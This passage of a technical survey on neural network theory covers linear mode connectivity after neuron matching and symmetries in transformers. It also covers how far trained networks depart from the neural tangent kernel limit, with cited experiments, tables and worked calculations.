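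2. Find the one-to-one pairing of the neurons with the highest total score. This is the linear assignment problem, for which fast exact algorithms exist.
3. Put B's neurons in the order of their partners in A, and move their outgoing weights with them, so that B still computes the same function.
4. Go on to another layer. The scores there have changed, because B's neurons in the neighbouring layers may have moved. Stop when no layer changes any more.

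Each step brings B's weights closer to A's or leaves the distance unchanged, so the method cannot cycle. It takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. In the example with two swapped neurons, it would undo the swap at once, and the barrier of 0.091 would disappear.

Ainsworth and colleagues also paired neurons by their responses to the training data, which worked about as well. They then trained the ordering of the neurons to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, which worked best but was much slower.

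### Width, depth and failures

For fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier completely. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found that VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks of normal width still had a barrier after matching, but that it shrank as they widened the networks and reached zero for the widest ResNets. *BUMP* (2026) reports that the networks had to be made 16 to 32 times wider, and that this worked only with layer normalisation, a way of rescaling the neurons' activity.

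Entezari and colleagues had measured the barrier without matching neurons. In shallow networks, it grew with width, peaked at about the size needed to fit the training data, and then fell. Adding layers raised it quickly. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, it stayed near the error of random guessing at every width they tried. In deep networks, width therefore lowers the barrier mainly by making a good matching possible.

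In the mean-field limit, a layer is a distribution of neurons, and two runs from different initialisations that approach the same distribution are like two random samples from it. As the width m grows, each neuron in one network has a closer match in the other. But if each neuron has D weights, the typical distance to that match shrinks only as m^(−1/D). For D = 10, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many neurons. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) draws on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement.

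The theorem of Entezari and colleagues has the same weakness. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. After the neurons of one network are suitably reordered, the output at a point on the straight line between the two networks' weights differs from the weighted average of their outputs by at most about m^(−1/(2d+4)), where m is the number of hidden neurons and d is the input dimension. With d = 10, halving this bound requires 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many neurons. Trained networks of moderate width do much better than these estimates, probably because their neurons use only a few of the possible directions.

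Matching also failed in several cases:

- On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67% but did not remove it.
- Early in training, Ainsworth and colleagues found no ordering that connected two networks. Linear connectivity appeared only gradually as training went on.
- They constructed two solutions that no reordering can connect. Stochastic gradient descent does not seem to find such solutions, so the conjecture, which covers only what it finds, survives.

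When matching fails, a better ordering of the neurons might still exist, so no experiment of this kind can refute the conjecture for a large network. Part of the ImageNet barrier came from averaging itself, which reduces the variance of the neurons' outputs. If two matched neurons have outputs with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75% of that variance, and the loss builds up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* (2022) rescales the averaged network's neurons to compensate, which cut the barrier between two matched ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from 76% to 20%.

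Connecting networks in pairs is also easier than connecting many at once. Even if networks B and C are each matched to A, the line between B and C may still cross a barrier. Sharma and colleagues found that barriers within groups of three matched networks fall as width increases. They conjecture that, for sufficiently wide networks, a single ordering of each network's neurons is enough to connect them all.

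Two networks can have a low barrier after matching and still compute different functions. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on different parts of CIFAR-100, matched them and averaged their weights. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but an ensemble of the two did better still. Reordering the neurons removes differences in how they are numbered, but the networks still make different predictions on new data.

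### Transformers and other symmetries

Rescaling layers, like reordering neurons, can change the weights without changing the function. In the small linear network, the weights (s, 1/s) and (1/s, s) compute the same function for every s, but with s = 10 the loss at their midpoint is about 600. Entezari and colleagues set such rescalings aside because gradient descent tends to balance the sizes of successive layers. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) studies these continuous symmetries and derives cases in which linear connectivity fails and conditions under which it approximately holds.

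Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many more symmetries. An attention head uses its query weights W_Q and key weights W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so multiplying W_Q on the right by any invertible matrix and W_Kᵀ on the left by that matrix's inverse leaves the head's output unchanged. Rotating the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, also leaves the network's output unchanged if all the weights that read from it or write to it rotate too. For a stream of 768 numbers, these rotations have 294,528 degrees of freedom.

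Reordering neurons and heads alone often leaves a barrier between transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for all of these symmetries together. They compared attention heads by the products of their weights, paired the heads and the neurons, and computed the rotation that brings the two residual streams closest together. They then refined this matching by training it to lower the loss. They found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models, and between independently trained image transformers.

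Theus and colleagues improved the result somewhat further by mixing neurons instead of pairing them one to one. Mixing generally changes the function slightly, so the improvement is weaker evidence that symmetry alone caused the barrier. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) states that linear connectivity typically fails for the raw weights and often appears once the symmetries are taken into account.

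Building networks without the symmetry gives a more direct test. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes earlier work that fixed some of each neuron's weights so that the neurons were no longer interchangeable. Independently trained networks of this kind were linearly connected without first matching their neurons. This supports the view that the freedom to reorder neurons causes much of the barrier in ordinary networks.

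Theorems for trained networks of finite width are still limited. C. Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna proved in 2016 that curves connect the minima of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and bounded the loss along each curve in terms of the number of weights and the smoothness of the data. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) also links the decay of barriers to how well such networks approximate functions. Its theorem applies to all weight settings below a given loss, not just those that training finds, but does not guarantee that the paths are straight. Neither result covers the deep networks in the experiments.

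### How much spread does the kernel limit allow?

Even in the kernel limit, predictions away from the training inputs depend on the random initialisation, so disagreement between runs does not by itself show that a network is far from the limit. Averaging M runs would divide the variance of these predictions by M, so ensembles would help in the limit too. None of the experiments above included a calculation of the kernel-limit spread for the same networks and images, so we cannot say whether 20% disagreement is more or less than the limit would produce.

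Suppose several runs start from the same weights but see the training examples in different orders. In the kernel limit, the gradients ∇f(x_i) stay fixed and every update moves the weights along them, so the final weights are the starting weights plus some combination of these N vectors. If the kernel matrix is positive definite and the loss is the squared error, only one such combination fits all the labels. The runs should therefore end at the same weights and make identical predictions. In the experiments of Fort and colleagues, however, changing only the order changed the predictions.

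The training error along the straight line between two such runs is an even clearer test, because it does not depend on the loss function. In the kernel limit, the outputs are linear in the weights, so a network halfway between two others outputs the average of their outputs. If both networks give the correct class the highest score for a training example, so does the average, and the training error on the line therefore cannot exceed the sum of the errors at its two ends.

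ResNet-20 fails this test. Its copies started from the same weights and fitted the training data well, but the training error between their weights rose to 90%, the level of random guessing on CIFAR-10. This network therefore cannot have stayed close to its linear approximation around the starting weights throughout training. The small network for handwritten digits passes the test, and so does ResNet-20 if its copies share the first 3% of training. This suggests that much of the departure from the kernel limit happens early.

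## How far are trained networks from what the kernel limit predicts?

The barriers between copies of ResNet-20 suggested that ordinary training leaves the kernel limit early, and measurements of the kernel support this. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) recorded the kernel matrix of ResNet-20 over 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the change between two kernel matrices as one minus their cosine similarity, which ignores overall growth. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, steady rate. Copies of the network that split after the fast phase stayed linearly connected. The slowdown also occurred with a constant learning rate, so the usual reductions in learning rate do not explain it.

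To measure how much the change reduced test error, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights, and trained only that. Switching at epoch zero gives ordinary kernel training. Switching after three or four epochs reduced the test error to at most a third of the error from kernel training, and switching after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as full training.

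The kernel limit also assumes small steps, so Fort and colleagues tried finishing the non-linear training at a very low learning rate. This still beat the linear approximation, but only if they lowered the rate within the first few epochs. Large steps therefore cannot be the only reason early training departs from the kernel limit. After those epochs, a fixed kernel describes slow training well, but this kernel already depends on the data.

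### Where kernels match or beat networks

A network can depart from the kernel limit's behaviour without predicting any better. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of network with their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 neurons. The convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, with or without pooling, which averages the last layer over all positions in the image. The basic networks used squared loss, small training steps and no regularisation. The last two columns show results with augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images. For those results, the networks also used weight decay, larger training steps and early stopping, and the kernels used a preprocessing method called whitening.

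| Test accuracy | One network | Average of 64 networks | Kernel | Network, augmented | Kernel, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 58% | 69% | 62% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61% | 71% | 67% | 86% | 71% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 81% | 85% | 77% | 87% | 84% |

A single fully connected network does much worse than its kernel, but averaging the predictions of 64 such networks does equally well. Kernel regression gives the mean prediction over all random initialisations, so it avoids the variation that a single network gets from its own initialisation. This variation seems to account for most of the single network's deficit. Lee and colleagues tuned the kernels' regularisation but left the basic networks unregularised, which slightly favours the kernels. However, even with weight decay, larger steps and early stopping, a single fully connected network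 reached only 55% accuracy without data augmentation.

The network with pooling outperforms its kernel without any of these aids. With data augmentation, all three networks outperform their kernels, although augmentation requires so much computation for kernels that it could be used with them only to a limited extent.

The kernel that corresponds to training only the output weights did about as well as the neural tangent kernel or slightly better, at 59%, 67% and 78%. Training the hidden layers therefore brought no benefit on this task in the kernel limit.

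These results also help interpret the lazy convolutional networks of Chizat and colleagues, which reached only about 60% accuracy and did not fit their training data. Lee and colleagues trained the linear approximation of their pooled network for more than 10 million steps, but its training accuracy stayed below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. Pooling increases the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels, so some components of the error hardly shrink during training. Solving the infinite-width kernel regression directly avoids this slow training and gives 77% accuracy. The kernel limit therefore loses less accuracy than the poor results of lazy training suggest.

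### How fast the error falls with more data

Whether a trained network or its kernel has the lower test error can depend on the size of the training set. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore measured how fast the test error falls as the number of training examples N grows. Vyas and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and fitted a power law N^(−β) to the test error.

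| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| The finite network's own kernel at the start | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The network's advantage thus grows with the amount of data. This held in every variation tested. The exponent was 0.262 with a learning rate ten times lower, 0.294 with full gradient descent instead of random batches, and about 0.28 with widths of 16 and 1,024 channels instead of 64.

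Vyas and colleagues used the kernel scaling, under which a wide enough network behaves like its kernel. If the kernel has a higher error than a narrower network, extra width must eventually raise the error. With 4,000 training images, they found that the error first fell as they widened the network and then rose towards the kernel's. The effect was stronger on a second task with 1,000 images of house numbers, where they could train networks up to 4,096 channels wide.

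They disagree with Fort and colleagues about timing. In their experiments, the kernel kept improving through most of training, following a power law in time. On an ordinary time axis, a power law looks steep at first and then flat, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also took the kernels of networks trained on between 1,000 and about a million images, and used each to fit the same 500 images. Kernels from networks trained on more images did better.

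### At what width does feature learning fade?

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, looked for the width at which the kernel limit begins to apply. They trained fully connected networks with three and four layers on small sets of images, with 20 runs for each setting. They measured the kernel's size by its trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, and the number of eigenvectors that matter by its effective rank, which is computed from the entropy of the eigenvalues.

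In the kernel limit, the trace does not change during training. In wide enough networks, its relative growth fell with width m, roughly as m^(−0.8) with three layers and m^(−0.7) with four, so doubling the width cut the growth by about 40%. The effective rank rose with width and then levelled off. In most cases, the growth began to fall this way and the rank levelled off at the same width, about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this width as the maximum that supports feature learning.

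They point out that the language model Mistral-7B has layers of 14,336 neurons, more than ten times as wide. Such models may still be far from the kernel limit, because the convergence theorems hold the number of examples fixed while the width grows. Vyas and colleagues note that kernel behaviour requires widths much larger than the training set, and language models have far more training examples than neurons in a layer. The crossover width would probably be much higher with more data, and Nikolaou and colleagues list their small datasets as a limitation.

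*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose weights are drawn from a probability distribution given the data, instead of found by gradient descent. Its analysis centers on the ratio of the number of examples, N, to the width, m. When N and m are of similar size, the main correction for fully connected networks is a single number that rescales the whole kernel. Convolutional networks can differ from the limit in more ways, which fits the pattern in the CIFAR-10 table.

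Other recent measurements show that the effect of width depends on the architecture and the task. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, in a regression problem on a sphere, networks' predictions and test error approach those of their kernel as the width grows from 64 to 512. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that a simplified attention layer gets farther from the kernel limit as its width increases.

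*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of an image transformer on ten training points and found that it settled within the first 50 to 200 of 800 epochs. Ten points is a very small sample, and a kernel that settles during training can still be far from the kernel at initialization.

### A target that no fixed kernel learns efficiently

Experiments cannot exclude that a better kernel would catch up. For some targets, there is a proof that it would not. Let the inputs x be Gaussian in d dimensions, and let the label depend only on one unknown direction w*, a vector of length 1:

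y = φ(w*·x)

When φ is the ReLU, the target is a single neuron, which we can split into mutually uncorrelated constant, linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. The linear part accounts for 73% of the variance of y, the quadratic part for 23%, and all higher-order parts together for 3%.

In d dimensions, there are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k, and any of them could matter, depending on w*. Kernel regression on N examples produces a weighted sum of the N functions K(·, x_i). Neither the kernel nor the inputs depend on w*, so averaged over all possible directions of w*, these functions can capture at most a fraction N/(d^k/k!) of the target's degree-k part.

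For d = 1,000 there are about 500,000 linearly independent quadratic polynomials. With 20,000 examples, any fixed kernel therefore misses at least 96% of the quadratic part on average, and it misses about a quarter of the total variance. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show more generally that, for the kernels of wide networks, kernel regression learns at most the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ when the number of examples N is much smaller than d^(ℓ+1). The ReLU has no cubic part, so the next improvement after the quadratic one needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 10¹² for d = 1,000.

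Gradient descent on a neuron can find the direction from far fewer examples. Suppose a student neuron σ(w·x) has a smooth, increasing activation with σ(0) = 0, and w starts close to zero. Its output is then almost zero, and the first gradient step moves w in the direction of

(1/N) Σ y_i x_i

The expectation of this average is w* times the mean slope of φ, which is ½ for the ReLU. Random error adds a vector of length about √(d/2N) perpendicular to w*. With d = 1,000 and N = 20,000, the expected vector has length 0.5 and the error 0.16, so a single step brings the neuron within about 18° of w*. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions would be almost perpendicular to w*.

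Misiakiewicz and Montanari complete the argument by citing a theorem about a target neuron with a smooth, bounded and strictly increasing activation. If the student has the same activation and N is at least of order d log d, the empirical loss has a single minimum, gradient descent reaches it, and the error on new data is small.

In a lazy network, the same gradient acts on every neuron, but each neuron moves only about 1/√m and keeps responding to its random starting direction. With about d log d examples, one neuron can therefore learn a target that an infinitely wide network with the kernel scaling cannot learn from d^k examples for any fixed k.

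Several related results show how far this gap extends:

- Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, bound the number of neurons instead of the number of examples. A network with fixed random hidden neurons cannot learn a single ReLU neuron unless its size or its output weights grow exponentially with d. Their bound is exponential because the target's weights may grow as a power of d while the permitted error stays fixed.
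- Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues proved in 2019 how the degree that random-feature and linearised networks can learn depends on the numbers of neurons and examples. They later showed that kernels do much better when the inputs vary mostly along the few directions that matter for the label. Photographs may partly have this property, so the gap for Gaussian inputs could overstate the one in practice.
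- Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi extended the positive result in 2022 to polynomials of several unknown directions. Under a condition on the target's second derivatives, one large gradient step finds the directions from about d² examples, whatever the polynomial's degree p, while a kernel needs a number that grows as d to a power proportional to p.

The argument for gradient descent depends on the average of y_i x_i. If φ is an even function, this average has expectation zero, so the first step contains no information about w*. Gradient descent then needs more examples or more time, as in the problems Glasgow and colleagues studied, where the initial signal is weak.

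A network that could find the direction may still not find it with small steps. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 1,500 neurons on 2,000 noisy examples in 1,000 dimensions. The target was a function of one direction plus a small quadratic term.

| Training method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, small steps | 0.369 |
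| Full gradient descent | 0.364 |
| Kernel regression with the starting kernel | 0.319 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, large steps | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.211 |

With small steps, the eigenvalues of the kernel hardly changed, and the network did worse than kernel regression. With large steps, one eigenvalue moved away from the rest, and its eigenvector aligned with the target. This result covers only one architecture and one target, but it shows that the training method can determine whether a finite network learns features.

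*Local Signal Adaptivity*, by Karp, Winston and colleagues, gives a different proof, for features whose location varies. Each image is made of many patches. One patch contains the signal, which is a fixed vector or its negative, and the others contain noise. The label is the sign of the signal. A linear filter adds up all the patches, so the total noise hides the signal. A small convolutional network learns both the filter and a threshold that sets weak responses to zero, which removes most of the noise. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent finds this solution efficiently, while the network's tangent kernel needs a larger model. In experiments with CIFAR-10 and MNIST images on noisy backgrounds, the kernel's accuracy fell much more than the network's as the noise grew.

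### How the kernel varies at finite width

Theorists also study finite networks by adding corrections to the infinite-width limit. With one hidden layer, the kernel at initialization is an average over m random neurons, so its variance across random initializations is of order 1/m. The variation can be much larger in deeper networks.

A deep ReLU network shows why. With the standard starting weights, each layer multiplies the squared size of the signal by the average of 2 ReLU(z)² over m independent Gaussian variables z. This average has mean 1 and variance 5/m. After L layers, the squared size is a product of L such factors, and its relative variance is

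(1 + 5/m)^L − 1 ≈ exp(5L/m) − 1

With width m = 1,000, the relative variance is 5% for 10 layers and 65% for 100. If the depth L grows in proportion to m, the variance does not go to zero as the network gets wider. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved in 2020 that the fluctuations of a ReLU network's kernel also grow exponentially with L/m, as does the kernel's expected change in the first training step.

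The depth at which the infinite-width limit fails depends on the architecture. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) confirms that this depth is proportional to the width m in fully connected networks. In linear recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step, the limit fails when the number of steps is of order √m. For m = 10,000, that is about 100 steps, compared with about 10,000 layers in a fully connected network. Suitably scaled residual networks have no critical ratio of depth to width.

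Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, measured both effects in convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels. They estimated the starting variation from 1,000 random initializations, then trained the networks to tell aeroplanes from frogs. When the starting weights were at the critical size, where differences between inputs neither fade nor explode from layer to layer, the relative variance depended almost entirely on the ratio of layers to channels.

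The kernel also turned further during training as this ratio grew. But with smaller initial weights and 256 channels, adding layers made the kernel turn ten times as far, while its variation across random starts hardly changed. So a kernel that is nearly the same for every random start can still change a lot during training.

Departing from the kernel limit did not by itself improve the predictions. The convolutional networks classified about 90% of the test images correctly at almost every ratio. Fully connected networks became less accurate as the ratio grew, and with large starting weights their accuracy fell to chance level, although they had reached the same training error.

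### Equations for a moving kernel

To describe the change during training, Jiaoyang Huang and Horng-Tzer Yau derived a hierarchy of equations in 2020. Write K_2 for the tangent kernel and r_i for the error on example i. The first three equations are

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ K_2(x, x_i) r_i

dK_2(x, x′)/dt = −(1/N) Σ K_3(x, x′, x_i) r_i

dK_3(x, x′, x″)/dt = −(1/N) Σ K_4(x, x′, x″, x_i) r_i

and so on. Each new kernel is the rate at which the previous one changes when the weights move along the gradient of an output. The full hierarchy is exact for smooth activations. To use it, one has to stop somewhere by treating one of the kernels as constant. Treating K_2 as constant gives the kernel limit.

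The sizes of the kernels show what this leaves out. For a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation and fixed random output signs, K_3 is a sum of m terms of size m^(−3/2). These terms have random signs and largely cancel, so K_3 is of order 1/m. K_4 is a sum of m terms of size 1/m². The output signs are squared in these terms, so they need not cancel, and K_4 is also of order 1/m. K_5 and K_6 are of order 1/m².

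Over a fixed training time, K_2 therefore drifts by order 1/m, and treating K_4 as constant leaves an error of order 1/m². Nikolaou and colleagues measured a slower decline with width, between m^(−0.7) and m^(−0.8), but their networks were deeper and used a different optimiser and loss, so their exponents are not a direct test of this calculation. Huang and Yau proved for deep networks that a truncated hierarchy can follow the kernel to any chosen precision, under conditions on the width and the data. Vyas and colleagues caution that finite-width theories of this kind still need much larger widths than people use in practice.

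### Can an expansion describe a distant minimum?

We can test the hierarchy by hand on the smallest linear network, which has output vw and label 1. For this network, K_2 = v² + w², K_3 = 4vw and K_4 = 4K_2. Training starts at v = s and w = 0, and the table below compares the true kernel at the end of training with three truncations of the hierarchy.

| Start s | True final kernel | K_2 constant | K_4 constant | K_6 constant |
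|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.02 | 100 | 100.02 | 100.02 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1 | 2.08 | 2.23 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.23 |

Two corrections are almost enough at s = 1, where training is no longer lazy. At s = 0.1, where the kernel grows 200-fold, adding corrections still improves the truncations, but slowly. The hierarchy can thus describe training when the weights move some way from their initial values, if training leads to a perfect solution.

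Predictions made by holding one of the K_r constant fail when training ends at a spurious minimum. For example, gradient flow on the earlier two-weight network with loss (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)² converges to a loss of 1 from v = 1 and w = 1.1. Holding K_2 or K_4 constant gives a predicted loss of zero. With K_3 constant, the predicted kernel becomes negative, which is impossible for a true kernel, and the predicted loss grows without limit.

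Adding higher-order terms to the kernel approximation does not let it describe training that ends at a spurious minimum. With one training example, we can measure progress by the accumulated error τ, the integral of y − f over time. The equations then become df/dτ = K_2, dK_2/dτ = K_3 and so on, so treating any of the kernels as constant makes K_2 a polynomial in τ. If training converges to a spurious minimum, the error never disappears, so τ grows without limit while the true kernel shrinks to zero. A polynomial in τ cannot approach zero as τ grows unless it is zero throughout.

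A similar obstacle remains with many examples. At a spurious minimum, K_2 has a zero eigenvalue in the direction of the errors, while a wide network starts with all eigenvalues positive. To reach such a minimum, the corrections would have to cancel the smallest eigenvalue, so they could not be small compared with it. An expansion in 1/m describes how the training path bends on its way to a perfect solution near the starting point, but it cannot explain why runs end at different losses.

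Large networks that do reach low loss are also hard to approximate from their initial weights. Vyas and colleagues report that higher-order versions of the kernel at initialization do not match the trained network's performance. Fort and colleagues found that an expansion around a later point in training does better, but by then the network has already entered the region where it will finish.

### Does feature learning need a non-convex loss?

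In the kernel limit, the loss near the start becomes almost convex and the features stop changing. Both follow from the same quantity. As the weights move, the gradient of an output changes at the rate

d∇f(x)/dt = ∇²f(x) dθ/dt

The second derivatives ∇²f also produce the only part of the Hessian that can have negative eigenvalues. If they vanish throughout the region training explores, the kernel stays constant and the loss is convex there. Feature learning and non-convexity in that region therefore both require nonzero second derivatives.

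*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, 2025) disputes the usual conclusion that hidden activations do not change in the kernel limit. Whether they change may depend on how one measures change, because the neurons' tiny movements add up to a distance of order 1 without turning any single neuron towards a direction such as w*.

A network can depart far from the kernel limit without getting stuck in a spurious minimum. The network with output vw has a non-convex loss and a kernel that can grow 200-fold, but it has no spurious minima. Mean-field networks are a stronger example because they are non-linear in the inputs. Their features change during training, and when time is rescaled to match the factor of 1/m in their outputs, the negative curvature for each neuron does not fade as m grows. Chizat and Bach's theorem still implies that training can only converge to a global minimum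 if it starts with neurons in all directions.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari apply this to the target that depends on one direction, w*. The neurons' initial weights have no preferred direction, and the input distribution is symmetric across all directions perpendicular to w*. Three numbers per neuron are therefore enough to describe training at infinite width: its output weight, the component of its input weights along w*, and the length of the rest of that weight vector. Numerical solutions of the resulting equation reach zero loss for suitable activations. A mean-field network would then learn the target from on the order of d examples, although part of this argument is still a conjecture.

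So feature learning needs the curvature that the kernel limit removes, but it doesn't need spurious minima. It also doesn't prevent them at finite width. In the six-neuron minimum of Safran and Shamir, five of the neurons nearly matched the directions of their teacher neurons.
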